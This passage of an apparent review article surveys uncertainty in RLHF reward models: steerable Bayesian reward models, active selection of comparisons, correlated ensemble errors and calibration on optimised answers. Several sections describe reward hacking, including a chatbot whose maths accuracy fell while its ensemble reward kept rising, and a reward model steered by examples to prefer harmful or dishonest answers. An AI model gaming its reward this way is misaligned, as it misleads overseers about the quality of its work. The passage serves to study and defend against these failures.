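Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, address a different kind of uncertainty, about whose standards the reward model should apply. Their model takes example comparisons as input before it judges a new pair, so users can change its criteria without retraining it. For each pair, it outputs a beta distribution over the probability that the first answer is preferred. The mean of the distribution is the Bradley–Terry probability, and a separate concentration parameter sets how narrow the distribution is.

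On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, accuracy rose from 60.5 per cent with one example to 70.8 per cent with 64. A standard Bradley–Terry model scored 70.2 per cent without any examples, so the new model's main advantage is that it can adapt to the examples it is given. When those examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers, it ranked such answers higher in up to 89 per cent of pairs. This adaptability is useful for studying different preferences, but it could obviously be misused.

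The training loss rewards fitting the labels and penalises distance from a uniform prior, with a weight of λ/N on the penalty. Hong and colleagues prove that the best fit for a training pair is a winning probability of

(1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

With λ = 0.1, this probability is 0.92 for one example and 0.994 for 16. It never reaches one, so the reward gap on training pairs stays finite. They describe this as a guarantee against overoptimization, but the theorem covers only training pairs, and overoptimization happens on new answers that a search selects for their high scores.

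The concentration isn't a good measure of epistemic uncertainty either. Its ideal value under this loss is 2 + N/λ for every pair, even when the calculation is extended to pairs on which the labels disagree. The loss itself therefore doesn't train the model to be less confident about an unfamiliar pair than a familiar one.

The prior improves calibration. Hong and colleagues reversed a share of the examples and checked whether the model reversed its judgements at the same rate. With 32 examples, the two rates differed by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.26 for a Bradley–Terry model trained with examples in its prompt.

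They also used the model to train a small chatbot on maths, multiplying the reward by a confidence term. The chatbot solved 53.8 per cent of the test problems, against 51.4 per cent with a Bradley–Terry reward and 50.4 per cent with a program that checked the final answers. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the result to 50.2 per cent, so the choice of λ mattered more than the choice between the two reward models.

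### Collecting fewer labels

Uncertainty can also help developers decide which answers people should compare. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses a Bayesian last layer with about 512 weights. For each prompt, the method chooses one answer by Thompson sampling. It then picks a second answer that is either strong or whose chance of beating the first is very uncertain. A parameter sets the balance between the two criteria.

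They tested this on a language model with 70 million parameters, using labels from another model instead of people. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model ranked 59.7 per cent of test pairs correctly, against 56.1 per cent with random selection, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5 and 54.9 per cent, from a single run. Accuracy with random selection was lower in the larger experiment, which more data shouldn't cause, so chance probably explains part of the difference. Both comparisons use whichever balance worked best on the test pairs. The study doesn't report how many labels the method saved for the language model.

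In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report that their method, tested on Google's Gemma models, matched standard training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. It updates the reward model and the chatbot as each batch of labels arrives, estimates reward uncertainty with a purpose-built network, and favours informative comparisons. Extrapolating from their results, they expect one million labels used this way to match a billion used in standard training.

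The tenfold saving can't all be credited to uncertainty, because standard training in this comparison used a fixed dataset, while the new method collected labels on the chatbot's latest answers. The new method also added a small positive amount to each training signal. Comparing it with random selection, using the same updates, would show how much the uncertainty contributes.

Other work suggests that random selection is a strong competitor. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reached this conclusion after testing a rule that first picks prompts on which the chatbot is uncertain and then filters pairs by their difference in reward. One likely reason is that a modern chatbot's own answers are already varied and relevant, which leaves less for a selection rule to improve. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found in 2022 that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing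 them at random.

### When every member is wrong

Disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members make. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much this matters. If J members have errors with variance σ² and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of the error in their mean is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The average variance between members, which serves as the ensemble's uncertainty, is σ²(1 − ρ). For four members with σ = 1, the corresponding standard deviations are:

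| Correlation of errors | Spread between members | Typical error of their mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

As the errors become more similar, the ensemble looks more certain while its mean gets worse. The middle row matches Afrin and Shihab's measurement that four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.8.

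They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can solve this. If every member gives one extra point to answers written in a confident tone, the scores are the same as if those answers really were one point better. Only outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a checkable solution, can distinguish the two cases.

The main test used an ensemble of five reward models to select one of 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Selecting by the plain mean of the models' scores gave a correct answer for 10.0 per cent of the problems, and selecting by the mean with an uncertainty penalty gave one for 10.8 per cent. No way of combining the scores was reliably better than the plain mean. A perfect judge would have reached 37 per cent. Compared with single models, ensembling raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points and reduced the overstatement of quality. The chatbot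 solved only about 3 per cent of the problems on a random attempt, so these results may not apply to stronger chatbots.

Reinforcement learning is more likely to exploit errors that the reward models share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a chatbot trained on the combined judgement of several models. Its accuracy in maths improved at first, then fell while the combined reward kept rising. The same happened with a single judge. Using more varied models is a partial remedy, which the results on separate pretraining support. Checking a sample of answers by other means throughout training is more dependable.

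### Familiar pairs and optimised answers

*RewardUQ* measures calibration on fixed pairs of answers, not on answers that a search has selected. In the example at the start of this section, only 2 per cent of random pairs include an odd answer, so the reward model's calibration error on such pairs is at most 0.02. That is below the 0.05 limit that *RewardUQ* used when choosing settings. But when the search picks the best of 1,000 answers, 75 per cent of its choices are odd.

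*RewardUQ* tests the estimates separately from reinforcement learning, which adds many other sources of variation. This is a sensible first step because a method that fails on ordinary pairs is unlikely to work under optimisation. A method that passes still needs a second test on the answers that best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning produces. Adding comparisons of those answers to the training data also helps the reward model correct its errors, as an extra ranking of the idle player did for Bayesian REX. This may be one reason collecting labels during training worked so well for Asghari and colleagues.

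This test is still needed with a penalty, because searching for a high penalised score favours answers whose uncertainty is underestimated, just as searching for a high unpenalised score favours answers whose reward is overestimated.

### Good answers that look unusual

The penalty depends on how unfamiliar an answer is, regardless of its quality. In the example with three answers, k = 2 selects A over C, even though C has a 79 per cent chance of being the better answer if the posterior is right and the errors are independent. Similarly, a correct proof by an unusual method could lose to a mediocre proof by a standard method. The effect can build up in reinforcement learning, because a chatbot that rarely writes unfamiliar answers gives people few chances to judge them.

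It is reasonable to accept this loss when a bad answer could do serious harm, as in medical advice, and to use a smaller k elsewhere, but a developer would need to know how often the penalty rejects good answers in each setting. Where time allows, it is better to ask a person to compare the answers when the mean and the penalised score rank them differently. Comparing A with C would help with this choice and also reduce uncertainty about similar answers in future.
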